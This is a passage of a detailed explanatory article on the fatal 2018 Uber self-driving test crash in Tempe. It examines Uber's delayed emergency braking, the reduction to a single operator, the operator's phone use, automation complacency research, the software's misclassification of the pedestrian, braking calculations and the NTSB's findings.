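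Uber did not answer the claim about motive directly. Its spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had reviewed its safety procedures and made many changes, and that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road". Uber also said that only a few people had received bonuses for reaching milestones, which some former staff blamed for careless testing, and that it had recently ended them. In its safety report, though, Uber conceded that some of its ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives". It had judged progress partly by how far the cars drove without human help, which could discourage operators from taking over when they should, even though Uber relied on them to brake in an emergency.

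### A warning about the operators

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber ATG's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the group, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the text that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology had behaved poorly. He also warned that operators lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) noted that The Information had checked his claims with current and former employees.

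*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reported that Miller complained of damage to cars nearly every other day and of "hitting things every 15,000 miles". This is hard to reconcile with the 37 incidents in the records that Uber gave the NTSB. The fleet drove about a million miles between September and December 2017 alone, which at Miller's rate would mean about 67 collisions. The counts may differ because the NTSB's figure covers only cars that were driving themselves at the time, while Miller may have included damage that operators caused when they were driving.

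Miller's warning matters here because the case for holding back braking depended on reliable operators, and he had told the people in charge that Uber's were not reliable. Nothing in the published accounts of his email suggests that he objected to action suppression itself. The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* listed the remedies he proposed: a smaller test fleet, more than one operator in each car, and permission for junior employees to halt testing if they saw a safety problem. Executives reportedly ignored the email, and Miller left the company three days after sending it. When asked about his allegations, Uber gave almost the same general statement it had given Business Insider.

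## The operator who was expected to brake instead

According to a footnote in the NTSB's final report, Uber expected its vehicle operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, and not if the system had made an error or mislabelled an object. The operator therefore had to judge within a second or two whether a hazard was real, which the software could not do reliably. Because no alert marked the start of action suppression, a car that was withholding braking after detecting a pedestrian would have felt much like one that had not detected her.

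The tablet on the dashboard could help operators a little in predicting what the car would do, but they had to look away from the road to check it. Ryan Kelley, who operated Uber's test cars in Pittsburgh from 2017 to 2018, told a reporter that he liked to look at the tablet to see "if the car was seeing what you were" and whether it was going to stop. (The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, holds a copy of the article.)

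### What the job involved

Operators also had to use the tablet to "tag" mistakes by the ADS, problems with the equipment in the car, and anything unusual outside, such as a stopped school bus. While the car was moving, Uber allowed only tags that took one or two touches and told operators to enter them as soon as they safely could. The tablet also demanded an operator's attention just after she took over from the ADS. Two icons appeared for ten seconds, and Uber asked her to press one if possible to record whether the situation had been hazardous.

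Uber trained its operators fairly thoroughly. The training lasted at least three weeks and included classroom lessons, a written test and a driving test. On a closed course, trainees practised reacting to motorised pedestrian dummies, including some that crossed away from a crosswalk. They then spent a week on their local routes with a mentor. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge as factors in the crash.

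It was harder to keep watching for hours while very little happened. Uber let its operators drive for up to ten hours, with a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours. They had to keep their hands and one foot hovering over the controls throughout.

Even an operator who did all of this had very little time. At 45 mph, she needed 42 metres to stop if she took one second to react and then braked fully, the same distance at which the software would first treat a stationary object as an emergency. If she took a second and a half to react, she needed 52 metres and had to start reacting half a second before the software declared an emergency. The one-second pause could therefore help only an operator who was already reacting when it began, or who reacted unusually fast.

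### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything of interest. During September and October, Uber merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that the new tablet made tagging simple enough for one person to do while watching the road, and that the change let the company run more test cars.

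The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified tagging. But one person now had to do more than before, and occasionally had to look away from the road to do it. Uber also no longer had a second person in the car who might spot a hazard the driver missed, and whose presence reminded her of her duties.

The event tagger was an imperfect lookout. As an invented example, if the driver looks away from the road a third of the time and the tagger independently looks away half the time, nobody is watching for a sixth of the time, compared with a third when the driver is alone. In practice, they might look down at the same time more often than this, and the tagger could only shout a warning, because the brake pedal was on the driver's side. The tagger's presence as a witness may have mattered more, because a driver is less likely to watch television next to a colleague whose job is to write down what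 goes wrong.

Ian Bennett, an operator in Pittsburgh from 2016 to 2017, said in the same article as Kelley that it was "easy to get complacent" without a second person.

A few weeks after Uber merged the two operators' jobs into one, its engineers stopped the software from braking hard by itself. Together, the two changes took about two months and left one person responsible for nearly every emergency stop. The NTSB thought the loss of the second operator was even more significant because the automated driving system had so few other layers of protection.

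### How Uber checked on its operators

Uber prohibited operators from using a phone while operating a car. Doing so was a critical infraction, and the penalty was dismissal. A camera in each car recorded the operator, so the company could have enforced the rule, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the videos. Uber said managers made random spot checks, then acknowledged that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a violation. It could not tell investigators how many checks it had made because it kept a record only when a manager found something wrong.

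Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine remedial training, although its policy called for dismissal. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone, but managers mostly looked at the video when they already had a reason to, so the number caught doesn't show how common phone use was.

Uber also encouraged operators to report one another. This must have become less effective once they drove alone, because the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone was no longer in the car.

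Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, joined Uber in June 2017. She first trained as an event tagger and switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October. No colleague reported her, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos before the crash. The company gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

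### What Vasquez was doing

About 15 minutes before she set off on 18 March, Vasquez took a phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. The inward-facing camera recorded this, but the phone was out of its view once she had put it down.

The NTSB used the same video to time her glances during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. She spent 34% of that time, or nearly eleven minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels a third of a mile. It happened on her first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

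In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. She began the last one about six seconds before impact. She looked up again with about one second left, coincidentally just after action suppression had begun.

Vasquez gave the NTSB a different account. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she was attending to the tablet just before the crash. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet also reported that she said she had been using neither phone.

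The recorded data contradict much of this. For the last 19 minutes of the trip, Vasquez did not touch the tablet and it displayed nothing that needed a response. She could have looked at it without touching it, as Kelley used to do, but the NTSB found that she was looking towards the bottom of the console, below the tablet. Police also obtained records from the companies whose video apps were on her personal phone. Her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip.

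The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* names the show as *The Voice*, a singing contest, and reports that the police said she was watching it at the time. The streaming records alone would not prove that, since a show can play without anybody watching, but they make a strong case when combined with where the phone was and how often she looked towards it.

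Marc Green, a human-factors consultant who has published a long critique of the investigation, gives another version of the operator's account in *Death By Uber 4*. In this version, she was using the messaging app Slack to communicate with Uber's base as part of her work, which differs from what she told the NTSB about the tablet. If it were true, Uber would have given her a task that competed with watching the road. Green thinks why she felt comfortable looking away for so long matters more than what she was looking at.

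### Why people stop watching

The NTSB counted 73 times that Vasquez had completed the route with the ADS driving. (Green counts 72, with the crash on the 73rd lap.) The NTSB concluded that her distraction was a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly after seeing it work well many times.

Researchers have found this effect in air traffic control and aviation crashes, among other settings. The NTSB, drawing on work that includes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that complacency is lower when the task is simple. People are also worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails, so they tend to supervise a more reliable system less attentively.

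One experiment the NTSB cites, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), tested this with a simple flight simulator on a computer. Volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for faults. The routine missed some, and the volunteers had to catch those themselves. For some volunteers, the routine caught faults at a constant rate, either about seven in eight or just over half. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with a constant rate were catching far fewer of the missed faults than those with an alternating rate. When volunteers only had to monitor the gauges, they caught the faults efficiently whether the rate was constant or alternating.

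This result supports the NTSB's objection to merging the two jobs, because the volunteers whose routine had constant reliability monitored well only when they had no other task. But all the volunteers met faults often, while an Uber operator might wait weeks for a real emergency. Removing the tablet would probably not have kept operators alert for a whole shift. Bennett said it was hard to stay fully vigilant when "nothing crazy happens with the car for months".

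*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating cues for people in automated cars, summarises several driver experiments that support this. According to a 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues, people rated their workload in automated cars at about half that of manual driving. Merat and Jamson (2009) found that drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than those driving manually, even when a sound signalled that they should take over. If Uber's car had sounded an alert when action suppression began, the operator would have had a better chance, but she would probably still have been slower than someone who had been driving all along.

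*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) proposes an experiment that is closer to Uber's design because the driver has to notice the danger without an alert. Participants supervise a partially automated car as it overtakes on a two-way road, until the automation fails and steers towards another vehicle. The paper also warns that partial automation can weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, although the law still holds them accountable.

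Some of this newer research mentions the Uber crash, not always accurately. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) groups it with two Tesla crashes in which, it claims, drivers failed to stay attentive despite receiving warnings. But in Tempe, the only alert about the collision came 0.2 seconds before impact. The paper also notes that the ability to stay attentive varies greatly between people. Uber could perhaps have found the operators who were best at it by watching its videos.

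Experiments may understate the problem. Green points out that volunteers know they are being studied and usually drive only briefly, whereas operators do the job for days on end. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) instead uses real-world videos to study situations that automated driving handled badly and how drivers responded. The videos are more realistic, but they cover only incidents, so they don't show how attentive drivers are on the many trips when nothing goes wrong.

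Green also objects to the term "automation complacency". He argues that investigators infer complacency from a crash and then use it to explain the crash, which is circular. This objection holds when the crash is the only evidence, but the NTSB had video of Vasquez looking away throughout the trip, and researchers can vary how automation behaves and measure how many faults people miss. Green accepts that people monitor reliable systems poorly. His main complaint is that using the term means blaming the operator's state of mind for a failure that her circumstances produced.

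Those circumstances do not explain everything she did. Many people lose concentration during a dull task, but she also started a television show, and the NTSB called her 26.5-second look deliberate. Complacency can explain why looking away felt safe, but she had put the phone within view before the trip began.

Uber had good reason to expect lapses of some kind. In 2016, a driver died in Williston, Florida, when his Tesla hit a lorry while the car's driver-assistance system was steering and controlling its speed. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause. In 2017, it recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused Uber of complacency in a statement attached to the Tempe report. In his view, the company dropped the second operator partly because testing was going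 so well.

### How attentive the operator had to be

Leaving every emergency to the operator is the best policy only if she catches more than 90% of real hazards, by a rough estimate that uses the invented costs from the earlier comparison of braking policies. Suppose Vasquez would have caught every hazard that arose while she was not looking at the console, and none that arose while she was. She would then have caught 66%. At that rate, the cost over 100,000 miles is 340 for leaving everything to her and 220 for waiting one second and then braking hard.

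Even 66% is probably too high, because the software was most likely to classify a situation as an emergency when the operator had not been watching and had missed the hazard earlier. One operator's trip cannot represent the whole fleet, and most of her colleagues may have been far more careful. But a policy that depends on operators catching more than nine hazards in ten leaves little room for the lapses that researchers have found in ordinary people, or for the glances at the tablet that were part of the job.

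*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study of experts' views, includes one expert's suggestion that developers either depend less on the driver or monitor the driver's attention in real time. In the months before the crash, Uber had come to depend more on its operators, and its cameras recorded their lapses without alerting anyone.

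Withholding emergency braking may even have made operators less attentive. Before November 2017, the car might brake violently if the software misclassified a shadow as a solid object, which would remind the operator that the software made mistakes. With action suppression, the operator might not notice the same mistake. The ride would have become smoother without the software getting any better at recognising hazards. People who relax when a system rarely fails will presumably also relax when its failures are hidden from them. This is an inference from the research, since the NTSB did not compare operators' attention before and after the change.

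## The last six seconds, and what braking could have changed

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, just after Vasquez had looked down for the last time. Herzberg was about 10 feet out from the median, and the car was 350 feet (107 metres) away, travelling at 44 mph. From then on, nothing blocked the car's view of her. The ADS tracked her until impact but never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road.

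The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from Uber's recordings. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact come from the NTSB, and the others are calculated from the car's recorded speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the point of impact | Label | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
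| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |
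| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction left the car's lane clear, so the ADS had no reason to slow down for her.

### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It was left with one position, which was not enough to calculate a direction of travel. At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software predicted that the vehicle would stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds it had recorded a few positions and predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane, as vehicles in that lane normally do. A tenth of a second later, the label began switching again.

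The lost history cannot be the whole explanation, though. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had about a second of uninterrupted tracking, during which Herzberg would have moved roughly a metre and a half sideways. The software still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it gave to bicycles in a traffic lane, and it evidently gave that goal more weight than her sideways movement.

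Herzberg's movement alone would have been enough to predict the collision much earlier. According to the NTSB's measurements of the road, the left through lane began about 20 feet from the median, and the car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet. Herzberg was 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, so she had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At that pace, she would have been about 42 feet from the median when the car arrived, well inside its lane. These positions are approximate, but she would have been in the car's lane at any steady pace between 3.5 and 7 feet per second.

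A program that made this calculation would not need to classify her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle. But it would raise false alarms, because sensors measure positions with small errors, cyclists wobble, and a car drifting towards a lane marking usually drifts back. The program could filter out many of these cases by assuming that road users will do what they normally do in their lane. Uber's software relied on that assumption so heavily that it failed to predict the path of someone who walked straight across two lanes.

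Consistently classifying Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian would probably have helped. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it kept the classification and measured their speed. The NTSB writes in its working paper that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of the software, which had a rule for pedestrians in that situation. In the final report's analysis, the NTSB more plausibly describes two separate failures. The software could recognise pedestrians but did not recognise her as one, and even if it had, it had no goal of "crossing the road here" to assign to her.

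The bicycle and the dark may both have made Herzberg harder to classify. All the labels after the first came from the lidar. She becomes visible in the recording from the ADS's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, so the cameras may have contributed little until then. Uber had trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but had not designed the software to account for that possibility.

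### The last second and a half

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed from "bicycle" to "other", and the software once more treated Herzberg as a stationary object. She was now partly in the car's lane, so it planned to pass to the right of her, the direction in which she was walking. The plan appeared to work for the next two sets of readings.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the label changed back to "bicycle". The software now predicted that the bicycle would travel along the car's own lane, directly in its way. This was still wrong, since she was about to walk out of the far side of the lane. The car no longer had room to steer round her. To stop in the remaining 22 metres, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s², or 0.85 g. The car could brake that hard, but the rate exceeded Uber's limit, so action suppression began.

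One second later, the car was 4 metres from Herzberg. It sounded the alert, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez, who had looked up during the pause, turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the ADS. Dashboard camera footage shows Herzberg looking over her right shoulder towards the car about a second before it hit her.

Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown began before Vasquez took the wheel. The recorded speeds suggest it did. The car lost 1.5 mph in the 0.18 seconds before she took over, slowing about three times as fast as it had during the pause, although readings so close together may be imprecise.

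At 3.6 seconds before impact, the ADS had planned to slow for the right turn at Curry Road, and this had already reduced the car's speed from nearly 45 to 40.5 mph. That was a larger reduction than anything the software did in response to Herzberg.

### Braking from 1.2 seconds

The standard equations of motion give a reasonable estimate of how much braking could have achieved once the software recognised the emergency. At that moment the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was 22.3 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds over the next 1.2 seconds. The estimates below assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the car continues straight ahead.

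| What the car does | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Brakes at once, at 0.92 g | Stops about 1.6 metres short |
| Brakes at once, at 7 m/s² (0.71 g) | 18 mph |
| Brakes at once, building up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ | 31 to 35 mph |
| Waits one second, then brakes at 0.92 g | 36 mph |
| Waits one second, then brakes at 7 m/s² | 37 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

The third row gives a range because the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for the turn. If the new braking builds on that deceleration, the car arrives at 31 mph, and if it builds from zero, at 35 mph.

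The first row is optimistic, because no brakes respond instantly. If full braking took effect a tenth of a second late, the car would hit her at about 6 mph, and a delay of two tenths would raise that to 14 mph. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact could therefore only just have stopped the car in time, and a real car would probably have hit her at low speed.

Braking might have delayed the car enough for Herzberg to get clear. The damage to the Volvo was slightly towards the passenger side, so she was past the middle of the car when it hit her. Braking at once at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by a little over 0.4 seconds. At a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second, she would have gone another two-thirds of a metre. That might have turned a direct hit into a glancing one, although the bicycle beside her also took up room. Within Uber's jerk limit, the delay would have been at most about a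 tenth of a second, because the car would have lost little speed while the braking built up.

The pause and the jerk limit did most of their harm in combination. If Uber had removed the pause but kept the jerk limit, the car would have hit Herzberg 4 to 8 mph more slowly. If Uber had kept the pause but let the car brake at 7 m/s² as soon as it ended, the impact would have been only about 2 mph slower. Making both changes would have cut the impact speed by 21 mph, far more than the two separate reductions added together. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time might have concluded that neither would help much.

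Lifting only the ban on mitigation braking would have slowed the car by about a fifth of a mile per hour. Only 0.2 seconds remained after the pause, and the jerk limit would have required the braking to build up gradually from zero.

### Recognising her sooner

Recognising Herzberg's path a second or so earlier would have made a bigger difference than any of these. At 2.5 seconds, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane, the car was 48 metres away. Stopping within Uber's limits took about 42 metres. If the software had correctly predicted her path at that moment, it would not have classed the situation as an emergency or paused, and the car would have stopped about 6 metres short of her with all of Uber's restrictions in force.

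To stop before reaching the pedestrian without exceeding the braking limits, the car had to respond by about 2.2 seconds before impact. Had it responded at 1.5 seconds, braking within those limits, it would still have been going 25 to 30 mph when it reached her. At 3.9 seconds, when her first few steps already pointed to a collision, ordinary firm braking of about 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. In a simulation Uber ran later, revised software recognised her early and avoided the crash.

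So the errors in classification and path prediction did more to cause this collision than action suppression did. But that is only a weak defence of action suppression, because a car needs emergency braking mainly when those earlier steps have gone wrong, and Uber's engineers knew that their car often predicted incorrectly. The software recognised Herzberg very late, but just early enough for braking to have made a difference.

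The same facts also make Uber's worry about false alarms easier to understand. In little more than four seconds, the software labelled one woman with a bicycle as three different things, switching repeatedly between labels. Software this erratic would presumably have raised many false alarms if Uber had let it brake hard on every prediction. But it could also miss a real hazard until the last moment, when a pause before braking would be most dangerous.

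### What the difference in speed was worth

A widely used estimate by Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), puts the average pedestrian's risk of death at 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. Interpolating between these figures gives a risk of a little over 40% at 39 mph, the speed at which the car hit Herzberg.

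Braking fully after the one-second pause would have lowered the impact speed to 36 mph and the risk to about 35%. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have lowered the risk to between a quarter and a third. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², the risk would have been below 10%.

These are averages over many people and vehicles, and Herzberg's chances were probably worse. Sport utility vehicles have tall fronts, and the impact pushed her under this one, which carried her along the road. People also die at the lower speeds. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Safety* (2018) examined 15 fatal crashes, including two at a reported 30 mph and others at 33 and 34 mph. An impact in the low thirties would have improved her odds but still left a substantial risk of death. She would very likely have survived an impact below 20 mph.

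### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded if Uber had left it on. Nobody knew exactly how City Safety would have tracked Herzberg, so Volvo ran 20 variations, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. In each, she walked in a straight line at a constant pace.

According to the NTSB, the simulated system recognised at 50 metres that she was on a collision course, sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car could avoid her without stopping.

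Braking 1.4 seconds before impact instead of 1.2 would have given the car nearly 4 more metres to stop. It would have had 26 metres and needed 21 to stop at 0.92 g, which leaves about a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond. Even at 7 m/s², it would have slowed to about 8 mph by impact. The simulated result is therefore physically plausible, provided that City Safety would have recognised her in time.

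There are good reasons to be cautious about that. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had a commercial interest in the answer. The result also fits poorly with City Safety's stated limits. The test car was going about 43.6 mph when braking would have begun, just over the 43 mph limit for pedestrians. Slowing it by the maximum of 28 mph would have left it at nearly 16 mph, yet all three simulated collisions were below 10 mph. The stated limits may be conservative, but the NTSB gives both sets of figures without reconciling them.

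Even if the 28 mph cap did apply, the car would have reached the point of impact about 1.1 seconds later than it did, and Herzberg would have walked about 1.5 metres further. She would probably have been out of the car's way.

Volvo's warning alone might have been enough. If Vasquez had heard it 2.5 seconds before impact and braked fully within 1.3 seconds, the car would have stopped just short of Herzberg. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it would have hit her at about 13 mph. Reacting that quickly would be hard for someone looking at a phone, but Uber's alert came 2.3 seconds later than Volvo's would have.

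A delay of about a second did not by itself rule out stopping for Herzberg. In the simulation, Volvo's City Safety waited 1.1 seconds between its warning and its braking, slightly longer than Uber's pause. Volvo also had to worry about needless stops, since it was selling the system to ordinary drivers. But City Safety sounded an alarm and began its wait when the car was still nearly 50 metres away, then braked hard if the driver did nothing. Uber's pause began at 22 metres, without an alarm, and ended with a gradual slowdown.

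### Tests on a track

Physical tests help show how real sensors would have performed, which a simulation with ideal sensors cannot. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, tried to reproduce the crash on a closed course. It used a standard 2017 XC90, driven at the speed of the Uber car, and a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Thatcham ran its test in the dark, according to the motoring site Paul Tan in *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided had Volvo XC90’s safety* (2018).

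This is the best evidence that City Safety would have helped, because it combines the right car, a similar speed, darkness and a pedestrian with a bicycle. However, the test used a dummy on a track. Uber's software had trouble with a real woman on a wide road, seen from a car coming out of a curve, and Volvo's might have had some trouble too.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, had not tested the XC90 since introducing its tests of automatic braking for pedestrians. So the NTSB looked at the programme's results for another Volvo, the S90 saloon, which had the same generation of equipment. The S90, travelling at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), avoided adults walking or running across its path. One of the tests used an adult running from the far side of the road, the side from which Herzberg came. The Uber car was travelling faster, at 44 mph, and a car needs about 40%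 more distance to stop from that speed than from 37 mph.

The programme also tested a child running out from behind parked vehicles. Euro NCAP found that the S90 avoided the child at up to 40 km/h (25 mph), but at higher speeds it only reduced the speed of impact. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, later tested recent versions of the S90 in daylight with a child crossing the road. At 25 mph, the car slowed by only 12 mph before impact, according to IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90*. The two organisations stage the test differently, and neither test closely resembles Tempe, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on when the pedestrian comes into view and how quickly the sensors respond.

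IIHS was nonetheless confident about Tempe. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said in August 2018 that City Safety would have prevented or mitigated the crash but was "never given the opportunity to intervene or even alert the test driver". Paul Tan's headline shortened this to a claim that the crash would have been avoided. Zuby was more cautious in an interview reported by Claims Journal (2018), an insurance trade publication, where he said it was *possible* that Herzberg would not have died. The tests support that claim, since they make a much slower impact very likely and avoiding the impact entirely more likely than not.

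Tempe was also a relatively easy case for automatic braking. Herzberg walked at a steady pace across a dry, open road with nothing to hide her. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary *Simulation models show that collision warning systems with full auto-brake and pedestrian* (2017) reports an estimate that Volvo's warning and braking system would prevent 24% of pedestrian deaths. The estimate came from a study of pedestrian crashes in general that used Volvo's own traffic simulator. Many of the people killed by cars step out too late or, unlike Herzberg, are not hit by the front of the car. The 17 successes out of 20 apply to this crash and would be a poor guide to how often City Safety saves a pedestrian.

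### What an attentive driver could have done

Uber's design relied on a person, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive one would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The estimate is a range because the car was still finishing a gentle curve under a highway bridge when its radar first detected her. Drivers in a curve tend to watch their own lane, so even an attentive one could have missed somebody standing near the median. When the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was entering the next lane, where a driver would normally look.

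The investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. Both deadlines fall about two seconds before impact, which looks too early. The NTSB notes that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and it appears to have subtracted that from the time available. But a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed, so the car could have started braking much closer to Herzberg than the subtraction implies.

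The earlier estimates show that the last moment for full braking was about 1.2 seconds before impact. An attentive driver would therefore have had about 2.7 seconds to brake after leaving the curve, or 4.4 seconds after the radar's detection, less a few tenths for the brakes to respond. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react after leaving the curve would have had about a second to spare. If anything, the NTSB understated the case when it concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash.

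Whether the driver could have braked in time depends on how early she could have seen Herzberg in the dark. Herzberg was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. Its small headlight pointed across the road. In the dashboard recording, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, her white shoes first. If the driver could see no more than the recording shows, she would have had about 0.8 seconds to react, and almost nobody brakes that quickly for something unexpected.

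Four nights after the crash, Tempe police returned to the site at about the same hour with the same car. An officer about Herzberg's height, also in dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at points along her likely path. A second officer drove towards the first and reported seeing her at the edge of the left-turn lane from 637 feet away, nearly ten seconds' travel at 45 mph. The second officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed Herzberg later. But a driver who reacted within a second and a half could have stopped in even a third of that distance. NTSB investigators at the roadside that night also found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her, and that the recording made the road look much darker than it was.

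## What investigators concluded and who was held responsible

For nearly eighteen months, the only official explanation of why the car had not braked was a short passage in the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018. In it, the NTSB wrote that, according to Uber, emergency braking manoeuvres were not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Many people took this as the reason Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off.

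The mistake was easy to make because the report mentioned two kinds of missing emergency braking and gave only one explanation. Connecticut Public's *NTSB: Uber Self-Driving Car Had Disabled Emergency Brake System*, an NPR story from the day the report came out, said that Uber's system disabled Volvo's AEB, then quoted the sentence about erratic behaviour in the next paragraph. Both statements were accurate, but their order suggested a link that the investigators had not made.

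Shorter accounts did not distinguish Uber's own emergency braking from Volvo's. Ten months later, Fortune (2019) still reported that Uber had disabled "the car's automated braking system" to reduce erratic behaviour. In 2023, NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) summarised the NTSB as criticising Uber for deactivating "its automatic emergency braking system", which could mean either system.

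Uber was worried about false alarms from its own unfinished software, which its engineers had good reason to distrust. The mix-up makes Uber's decision look worse than it was by suggesting that the company switched off a finished product, which Volvo sold in ordinary cars, because it braked too often.

### The corrected account

On 5 November 2019, the NTSB released more than 400 pages of working papers, and the board adopted its final report two weeks later. These are the main differences from the preliminary report:

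| Subject | May 2018 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection of Herzberg | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds, at 44 mph |
| First label | Unknown object | Vehicle |
| Software recognises the emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Emergency braking by the ADS | "Not enabled" | Held back for one second, then allowed within limits if it would prevent the collision |
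| What counts as an emergency | Deceleration above 6.5 m/s² | Deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³ |
| Alert to the operator | None in the design | At the end of the one-second pause, 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Why Volvo's AEB was off | No reason given | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands |
| Street lighting | Did not directly light the place where Herzberg crossed | Lit her path well enough for a driver to see her |
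| The operator's phones | Neither in use, according to the operator | One streaming a television show throughout the trip |

The investigators had repeated Uber's summary of its design, that emergency braking was "not enabled." The summary was wrong about how the software worked but nearly right about what the car would do, because after the pause the car would rarely brake hard for a real hazard that stayed in its path.

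By November 2019, the investigators had concluded that the road was light enough for the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to see someone on it, and that she was looking at a phone. These findings made her look more responsible than she had in May 2018, when a reader could have believed that she was checking Uber's equipment and that the road was too dark for her to see anyone.

News coverage of the new documents focused on a different fault. Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. This fairly summarised one sentence in the working papers, although the software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. The article did not mention action suppression, so it did not show readers who had been told in 2018 that Uber turned the brakes off how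 the braking actually worked.

### What the board found about braking

Of the 19 findings in the final report, eleven concern Uber ATG, three concern regulators, two concern the operator's attention and one concerns Herzberg. The other two rule out causes such as mechanical faults and a slow emergency response.

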